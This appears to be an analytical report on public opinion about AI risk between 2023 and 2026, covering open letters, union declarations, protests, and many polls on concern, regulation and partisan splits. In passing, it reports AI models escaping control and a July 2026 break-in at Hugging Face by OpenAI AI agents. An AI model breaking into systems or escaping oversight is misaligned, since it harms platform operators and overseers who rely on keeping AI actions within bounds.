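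The organizers asked for public buy-in, which made public opinion part of their demand, but they did not define how to measure it. One measure is the institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults from that autumn. According to figures that a reader posted under plex's announcement, 64 percent felt that superhuman AI should not be developed at least until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development".

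The campaign's sponsor also sponsored this survey. Few people would choose something described as fast and unregulated, and most would want even a household appliance to be "proven safe". A neutral sponsor might have found less support for delay. But the gap between 64 and 5 percent is too wide for wording to explain all of it, and it is consistent with YouGov's 2023 results.

### Unions, employees and chief executives in 2026

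In 2026 the appeals came from new groups. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, drew support from organizations that seldom work together. Its endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America, along with groups that campaign mainly about catastrophic risk, such as PauseAI and ControlAI. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), presented the declaration as the goals of an emerging "pro-human movement".

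Union support matters here because unions have members, staff and election experience, which most AI safety groups lack. But an endorsement by a union's leaders doesn't show what its members think, and the declaration covers much more than extinction. Its five headings include keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding AI companies responsible. The petition for it, *Pro Human Declaration*, has a goal of one million signatures and appeals to concerns about billionaires, spying, propaganda and AI's effects on children.

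In July, employees of the AI companies followed with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not yet ask for one.

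The letter launched on July 28 with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, and included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) connected the request with recent incidents in which AI models had escaped control. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. The extinction statement three years earlier had much the same purpose. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

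The employees' letter is stronger evidence of alarm among experts than the celebrity signatures of 2025, because the employees knew the systems at first hand and many had a financial interest in their employers' growth. But they were self-selected, so the letter does not show what most of their colleagues thought.

Their employers backed a slower pace within two months. In September, an Anthropic engineer named Jacob Coxon resigned in a public post that called for a pause. On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the idea the same day. Of the four, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter. That letter had asked for a six-month pause, while Amodei set no fixed period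 and wrote that "Progress will still seem fast."

Berkowitz described people as "panicked" about doom, with the midterm elections 51 days away. A reporter's impression of the mood is useful, especially as an account of what people in Washington believed, but it does not measure how many people were worried. The events of that September do not show whether the executives were responding to the public, to legislators or to what their own systems had done in tests.

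### Publicity, regulatory capture and present harms

Critics often accused the signatories of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules on itself to its own advantage, for instance through licenses that only large companies can afford. Warnings of enormous danger can also serve as advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. The venture capitalist David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

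*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written from a different political position, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead loses least if everyone slows down together. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), also links the warnings to the coming share sales and the companies' political aims before the midterms.

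In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept up its warnings even when people accused it of hype and regulatory capture. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

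OpenAI's pause is the best of these replies because it involved a sacrifice and did not depend on a law. It answers part of Sacks's challenge, though a pause that a company can end at will is less valuable than one that outsiders can check. Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so a company that believed its lead was small could slow down very little and still claim to follow his proposal.

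Suspicion of motive also fits some signatories much better than others. Altman and Amodei ran companies that rules might favor, but Bengio ran a research institute, and Hinton had left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the pause letter, because its demand would have hurt the leading laboratory most. Musk might have gained time for his new company to catch up, but that does not explain why a thousand other people signed. A company may also describe a real danger because doing so is useful to it. Its motive is a reason to examine the rules it proposes closely, but does not show that the danger is false.

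Another objection was that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that AI companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centers, surveillance or war. "These systems are already used to kill people," she said of military AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had answered a similar complaint in 2023. He wanted companies and governments to address misuse and misinformation as well as the risk of extinction, and he noted that few people had thought about pandemics before Covid.

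Researchers have since run experiments on whether warnings about extinction crowd out other worries. The campaigns give some reason to doubt that they do. As organizers tried to reach more people, they talked more about present harms alongside catastrophic risk. The 2023 statement mentioned only extinction, whereas the Pro-Human petition of 2026 is mostly about jobs, children, surveillance and corporate power.

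### How many people marched

Joining a protest takes more commitment than signing a letter or petition. PauseAI, which formed in 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI development, held what it called its largest rally in London on November 21, 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the crowd at around 1,000, while *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (Haberler, 2026) reported only "hundreds". Two weeks later, the environmental group Extinction Rebellion and a newer group called Pull The Plug led hundreds more along a similar route to Downing Street, behind giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

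The second march was largely about issues other than catastrophic risk. Its placards included "Stop AI before it stops us", but Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to protest about misinformation, surveillance, copyright, public services and the environmental impact of data centers, and did not mention extinction. Adding the two crowds together would overstate the number of people who marched about catastrophic risk, and could count some people twice.

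Other protests were smaller. About two dozen people gathered outside a technology conference in San Francisco on September 17, 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Press attention was very favorable to protesters at the time, because Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had called for a slower pace five days earlier. In the same week, campaigners went to Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent (IBTimes UK, 2026, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*).

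The most ambitious American effort was a national walkout on October 20, two weeks before the midterms. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed partners with far more members than any AI safety group, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. In San Francisco, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters and asked Congress for regulation as well as a freeze, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The list of partners shows that established organizations had come to see AI as worth campaigning on, but it is weak evidence of turnout, because a group can endorse a walkout without its members taking part.

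Opponents questioned whether the protests were spontaneous. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked protests in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland. But nearly all protests have organizers, and printed T-shirts do not make protesters insincere. Two dozen protesters would also be a small turnout for a campaign to manufacture panic.

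AI protests were far smaller than those of the movement to freeze nuclear weapons, which also warned of a catastrophe that had not happened and asked rival powers to stop together. In June 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York, or roughly one for every 230 Americans. PauseAI's largest rally, at the higher estimate, drew about one for every 70,000 people in the United Kingdom. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the freeze campaign could draw on nearly four decades of fear and organizing since Hiroshima, while PauseAI had existed for three years. However, PauseAI's shorter history alone does not explain a gap of about three hundred times.

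Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), a newspaper report on one of Germany's first such rallies, in Berlin that September, asked in its headline why worry about AI drives so few people onto the streets. It profiled Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old who had given up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist. Years earlier, he had thought that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they could not control, and that if someone did, other people would deal with it. The students in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment may have thought something similar. This is only one activist's recollection, but it suggests how a person can take a danger seriously and still not protest.

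Protest turnout mostly measures how well a cause is organized and how much its most committed supporters will do, so small crowds do not prove that voters were indifferent. Many people vote on inflation, for example, though hardly anyone marches against it. The history of gun permits shows that highly committed supporters can matter a great deal. At the end of 2026 the AI protesters seemed to be committed but few in number.

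Some campaigners tried to use a large audience to put direct pressure on legislators. In the autumn of 2026, popular online video creators, including Mark Rober and the makers of the science channel Kurzgesagt, launched Team Human, a petition for a global slowdown through international agreements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, introduced it as a public movement. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* advertised creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, but that total counts many people more than once and does not measure support for an international agreement.

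The petition's sign-up form is more politically useful than its audience figure because it asks for a postal code, which lets the campaign send each signature to the signer's own representative. CAIS promised to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. A representative can ignore 65,000 names from all over the world more easily than 500 from one district. Even those 500 would show only that constituents had filled in a form, which takes a minute and doesn't commit them to voting on the issue.

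## Surveys of concern and support for regulation

Surveys reach people who would never sign a petition or march, and repeating a question in the same words can show whether opinion has changed. Between 2021 and the end of 2026, American pollsters recorded a large rise in concern about AI in 2023 and a smaller, less certain one in 2026. Support for regulation was high in nearly every poll, but the level depended heavily on the question asked.

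### Concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and it was still 52 percent when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026.

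Nearly all of the increase in concern came in one year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The national figure hardly moved over the next three years, even though AI improved greatly. This pattern suggests that people formed a lasting opinion when they discovered what the technology could do, rather than growing steadily more alarmed as it advanced.

The overall share stayed flat, but some age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 percent. The age groups are small, so a change of a few points could be chance, but these shifts were 13 and 12 points. Young adults were the least worried group in 2021, but the share of them who were more excited than concerned fell from a quarter that year to 11 percent in 2026.

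Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup ask a different question, whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought so fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then returned to 39 percent in 2026. Young adults again changed most, from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Pew found no similar dip. Gallup asks about AI's effects and Pew asks about feelings, so perhaps people were finding AI useful while remaining uneasy about it.

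In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55 percent of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, up 11 points in less than a year (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). The figure was 53 percent in late September (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Pollster | Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
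|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55%, then 53% |

Gallup and Quinnipiac got very different figures from similar questions in 2026, mainly because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. Only 13 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had no opinion, so most people who might have taken a middle position picked a side.

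The same thing may explain why Pew's figure is so much lower than NBC News's September figure. Of more than 7,000 adults in NBC's survey, 70 percent were more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). In Pew's June survey, 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. If half of them had leaned toward concern when pressed, Pew's figure would also have been about 70 percent, so the gap could exist even if opinion did not change between June and September.

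Similarly, a low positive rating for AI does not necessarily mean that everyone else is hostile, since many people have mixed or neutral views. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, but did not name the poll. Gallup found that only 9 percent of people thought AI did more good than harm, but most of the rest thought it did equal amounts of both.

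### Where the "90 percent" figure came from

In late September 2026, International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reported that 90 percent of Americans were "more fearful than excited" by AI's rapid development. It attributed the figure to a CNN poll by the research firm SSRS. If that figure were right, concern would have been nearly universal six weeks before the midterms.

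SSRS interviewed 1,206 adults on September 16 and 17, according to *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (Kim, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site. Eighty-eight percent were worried about the possibility that AI would one day surpass human intelligence, and 12 percent were excited about it. Eighty-two percent were worried about rapid AI progress fundamentally changing how people live.

The "90 percent" is therefore 88 percent rounded up and wrongly applied to the pace of development in 2026. The 88 percent describes feelings about a future AI smarter than people. "Fearful" is also stronger than "worried" or "concerned", and the International Business Times article switches between "fearful" and "concerned". The two answers add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for people who felt both. SSRS also did its interviews within a week of the leading AI executives' call for a slower pace,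 when news about AI was unusually alarming.

The 82 percent figure is still very high. It means that most people who feel both worried and excited about rapid change in their lives lean toward worry when they have to choose. It is not comparable with Pew's 52 percent, so it does not show that concern had risen by 30 points since June.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast

In three polls from early 2026, most respondents said AI was moving too fast. Blue Rose Research surveyed 8,559 people online in January, and 57 percent held this view, according to Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns on climate policy. The share was 59 percent in a Fox News poll of registered voters that month, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*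 (2026) reported a share of 63 percent for February.

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent held that view. The highest figure, 71 percent, came from a 2026 YouGov poll for The Economist, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

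| Survey in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Power, January | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| Fox News poll in RealClearPolling, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | – | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| AP-NORC poll in Labow, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

The Pew and AP-NORC figures don't measure quite the same thing, although they look like a steady trend. Sixteen percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's gave one of the three answers. Among people with an opinion, 75 percent in Pew's February survey and 65 percent in AP-NORC's September survey thought AI was moving too fast. The drop probably doesn't mean that people became less concerned, because some who might have told Pew they were unsure may have told AP-NORC that the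 pace was about right. In both surveys, a clear majority thought AI was moving too fast, and hardly anyone wanted it to go faster.

### Support for rules and for slowing down

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, reported in the summer of 2023 that 72 percent of US voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Later polls by other organizations gave similar results. In a 2024 Pew survey, 58 percent said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21 percent said it had gone too far, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*.

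The best repeated measure of support for regulation in 2026 comes from two University of Pennsylvania surveys. In the first (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), conducted in February and March, 65 percent of respondents thought the government regulated AI too little. In the second, in June and July, 68 percent did. Each survey had about 1,300 respondents, so the rise could be chance. Only 8 percent each time thought the government regulated AI too much. In CNN's September poll, 71 percent said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, which is consistent with a slow rise but came from a different pollster.

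Support was higher still when pollsters asked people to choose between safety and speed. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it.

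Both questions appear to test whether people would accept a downside to regulation, but slower development is a weak test because most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. For many of them, a slowdown was a benefit. A harder question would have made respondents choose between the rules and something they wanted, such as cheaper medical care or a tool they used every day.

More people wanted to slow AI than to stop it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) accurately combines these two groups as "nearly eight in 10", but that figure is not evidence of majority support for a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, also found that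 Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

### How wording changes support

Mentioning China in a poll question can considerably reduce support for regulation, depending on the wording. In December 2025, Fox News mentioned China in a question to 1,001 registered voters, and about eight in ten still preferred careful development to rapid development. Similarly, when the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and a race to build the most powerful systems first, 75 percent in each party chose caution, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*.

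In March 2026, the pollster Scott Rasmussen worded the choice less favorably to regulation. He asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow countries like China to lead the world in AI. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that 43 percent thought limited regulation was riskier, a plurality rather than the earlier large majority, while 33 percent thought strict regulation was riskier and 23 percent were unsure.

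Almost anyone can support "careful" development without committing to any law. Rasmussen's question asked about "strict government regulations" and also named what the United States might lose. His result is therefore better evidence of how the public might divide after a campaign in which both sides advertised. Support for regulation still led, but the argument about China made the margin much smaller.

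Many people also want to beat China and slow AI down, without deciding what to do if the two conflict. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China was important, according to Claims Journal, while 81 percent put safety before innovation. In an AP-NORC poll that month, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal in the government's approach to AI, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump's main argument against a slowdown is the need to compete with China.

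Costs to the household have larger effects. RealClearPolling described a poll in which 37 percent supported new data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Support fell to 23 percent if the centers cost people $5 a month and to 12 percent at $50. In this case, the cost made people more willing to restrict AI, but the same sensitivity could reduce support for new AI rules if they raised prices. The large majorities for safety rules all came from questions that didn't mention a price.

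Support for a policy also depends on the reasons given for it. *Views of AI and data centers*, by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, tested replies to an argument for building more data centers. A reply about protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their fair share beat the argument by 44 points. A reply about slowing or stopping construction, which also attacked "tech billionaires", beat it by only 4. Both replies involved some restraint on the industry, but people far preferred conditions on growth to an attempt to prevent it.

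### Who paid for the polls

Advocacy groups sponsored many of the surveys that found the highest support for regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. When asked to choose between policies for advanced AI, voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. In a separate set of questions, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82 percent said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show it was controllable.

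The last two figures came from agree-or-disagree questions, and some people agree with almost any reasonable statement. It is also hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch unless the pollster supplies one. The result shows that voters like the principle, but it is little evidence of whether they would still support a law after a company argued that the switch would make its products less reliable.

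Demand Progress, another advocacy group, asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" by developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. Of the adults surveyed, 63 percent answered yes and 20 percent were unsure. Because the question itself gave examples of the danger, the share who were unsure is perhaps more surprising than the majority who said yes.

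Sponsors with an interest in the answer did not always get higher numbers than neutral ones. Climate Power published the lowest 2026 figure for the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast, while Quinnipiac University found as much support for independent safety standards as the AI Policy Institute found for an off switch. Gallup's partner in 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so it had little reason to want a poll to show that 80 percent of Americans would accept slower development. That makes the result more convincing than a similar one from a safety group.

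A poll's sponsor seems to have the most influence when choosing which questions to ask. Groups that favor regulation ask about off switches and proof of safety, while groups that oppose it can ask about China taking the lead in AI. Both sides can publish honest figures and still leave readers with opposite impressions. Lawmakers faced rival polls of this kind in 2024 over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

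### What predicts support for regulation

Party was the strongest predictor of views on AI regulation in Annenberg's figures. In June and July 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought there was too little. The share varied less by age, from 74 percent of people under 30 to 64 percent of those aged 30 to 49.

Support for more AI regulation was modestly lower among heavy users of AI (63 percent) than among people who did not use it (71 percent). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* also found that regular users had a much less negative view of AI. Most heavy users still wanted more regulation, so growing use of AI alone is unlikely to end majority support for it.

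Knowledge does not seem to reassure people either. The Future of Life Institute (2025) scored its respondents on how well they could judge what AI can do. High scorers were even more likely than others to see the risks of expert-level and superhuman AI as good reasons not to develop it. People who follow the subject because they are worried would also score well, so the survey cannot show that learning about AI makes people more cautious.

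Trust also predicts support for regulation. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock et al., 2025) used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, whose supplement on AI policy had 1,099 American respondents. People who saw greater risks in AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Trust in government may matter because people who consider a danger serious can still oppose regulation if they think the regulator is incompetent.

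The effect of trust in government may depend on who is in power. In early 2026, 63 percent of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which a majority was confident that it could. Republicans are also less likely than Democrats to want more regulation. Since the people who trusted the government most in 2026 often didn't want it to do more, the pattern from 2023, when Joe Biden was president, may no longer hold.

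Politics also mattered in Germany. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding Support for AI Regulation*, analysed a 2023 German survey using a Bayesian network, which models how the probability of each answer depends on other answers. Researchers can use it to estimate how a change in one answer would alter the rest. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on people's views of policy. Awareness of European regulation depended more on whether people looked for information about AI. These associations do not prove that changing someone's view of a policy would change their support for regulation.

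### Opinion before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident resembled the "warning shot" that some strategists had expected to change public opinion. Pew's June survey came too early to show any reaction, and Annenberg's survey ended in July, when few people could have taken in the news.

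The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life. The share expecting more harm than good fell from 55 percent in March to 53 percent in late September, two months after the break-in. The September poll of 1,202 adults had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the March poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the 2-point fall is roughly 5 points, so a real increase of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

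This is weak evidence that people ignored the incident, because the question was about their day-to-day lives. Few Americans use Hugging Face, and someone could become much more afraid of losing control of AI without expecting more trouble from a chatbot. Asking the same question about catastrophic risk just before and just after July would have been a far better test.

Other measures did change. Opposition to a local data center rose from 65 to 72 percent between the same two Quinnipiac polls (Claims Journal). Navigator found that AI's favorability fell sharply between December 2025 and September 2026 (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026). AP-NORC found more concern about AI's environmental impact than a year earlier (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026). But rising electricity bills explain opposition to data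 centers better than a break-in does, and Navigator's comparison covers nine months in which much else happened.

YouGov's survey of September 18 to 21 is the most suggestive of a late change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported rapidly growing concern. By then, Amodei had called for a slower pace and the heads of rival companies had agreed with him. Any increase in September could have come from the break-in, the executives' warnings or politicians who had begun to campaign on AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that most Americans considered AI bad for society in October, but a single poll cannot show when opinion changed.

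The July break-in did not produce anything like the 14-point jump in Pew's series between 2022 and 2023. Millions of people could try ChatGPT and judge AI for themselves, whereas the break-in involved computer systems that most people had never heard of.

### How evenly the majorities cross party lines

Pollsters and campaigners often describe concern about AI as bipartisan. Whether the description is accurate depends on the question.

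| Position | Pollster and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI needs an off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup poll in Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| The government regulates AI too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | CNN poll in Kim, September 2026 | 85% | 63% | 22 |
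| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC poll in Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The parties are close on questions of principle but more than 20 points apart on how things are going. One likely reason is that Trump was president and opposed new rules, so a Republican who said the government was doing too little was criticizing him. The parties also can't differ much on an off switch when almost everyone supports one.

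The gap is fairly new. Republicans had been the more concerned party in Pew's surveys since 2021, but by June 2025 the two were level, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, according to Pew findings reposted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Concern about human extinction has changed similarly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that it rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it was nearly unchanged, at 45 and 44 percent.

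The parties moved apart because Democrats became more worried, while Republicans' level of concern changed little. This is milder polarization than if the parties had moved in opposite directions. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation even rose from 53 to 58 percent between the winter and summer of 2026.

Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, while 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to deal with AI. Many people who wanted rules on AI therefore had no obvious party to vote for.

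The Republican majorities are less secure. Fifty-four percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and a shift of five points would turn that majority into a minority. They held this view even though Trump, the leader of their party, was publicly arguing against a slowdown. But they had not yet been through a long campaign in which Republican candidates across the country argued that regulation would help China.

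## Which AI dangers people worry about

People who tell pollsters they worry about AI may be thinking of fake videos, job losses or human extinction. This matters to strategists who hoped public alarm would help prevent a catastrophe, because a law that addresses one of these fears can do nothing about the others. In the most useful surveys, the same people answer questions about several dangers.

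### Deepfakes, privacy and human oversight

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults between March 31 and April 2, 2026, and asked each about ten possible effects of AI, chosen at random from a list of 15. Separate questions covered human extinction and, for people with jobs, losing their own jobs.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
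| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% | 75% |
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 46% | 74% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Worse mental health problems | 43% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 65% |
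| End of the human race (separate question) | 18% | 45% |
| Losing one's own job, hours or pay (workers only, separate question) | 14% | 36% |

About 730 people rated each danger, so gaps of a few points mean little. The ranking is also more informative than the percentages, since respondents could call every danger very concerning. Job replacement ranked only 11th of the 15 dangers by the share of people who were very concerned, the strongest answer available. Far fewer were very concerned about extinction, half as many as about biased AI.

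Human oversight ranked second, which is more encouraging for people who worry about catastrophe, because it is the item closest to losing control of AI. But the item is vague, and someone who worries about it may be thinking of an insurer's software rejecting a claim rather than a machine that resists being switched off.

A smaller study produced a similar order. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 people, recruited online in October 2025, to rate descriptions of 16 concerns from 0 to 4. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control, job losses, concentrated power, autonomous weapons and the gradual handing of control to AI. Only the top three scored clearly higher than the bottom 12, so the order from fourth place down is uncertain. The gradual handing of control to AI may also have ranked lower because its description used advertising and social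 media feeds as examples.

YouGov's list of 15 had no item on children or electricity bills. In a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, however, 79 percent were concerned about its effect on children's development. Slightly more were concerned about misinformation (84 percent) and privacy (83 percent), and about half as many (41 percent) feared that a technology would end the human race. The question also covered phones and social media, so it is unclear how much of the worry is about chatbots. Electricity bills come up mainly in polls about data centers, so they are hard to rank against the other dangers.

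### Other people's jobs and one's own

Worry about jobs depends heavily on whose jobs the pollster asks about. In YouGov's spring survey, 76 percent were concerned about AI replacing human jobs, but only 36 percent of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Travis M. found the same imbalance for AI's effects overall, with 43 percent of participants more worried about society than about their own lives and 2.4 percent more worried about themselves.

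The longest series on personal job fears comes from Gallup. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. This was a record, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026). The share was 13 percent in 2017, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's report on the survey, *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026). In 2026 it was 34 percent among people aged 18 to 44 and 19 percent among older people.

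Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in August, and not all of them had jobs, so the size of the one-year rise is uncertain. A YouGov series shows much less change. YouGov (2025) reported that in July 2023, 35 percent of workers feared losing their job or hours to AI, and that the share was the same in June 2025. It was 36 percent in spring 2026. The increase Gallup found may have come in the summer of 2026, between YouGov's latest survey and Gallup's. YouGov also asks about reduced hours or pay, which may be why its figure started higher.

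Americans are more pessimistic about the country as a whole. A Pew survey in June 2026 found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent two years earlier, and only 5 percent expected more jobs (TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026)). But in YouGov's spring survey, only 2 percent said they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 74 percent said it had happened neither to them nor to anyone they knew.

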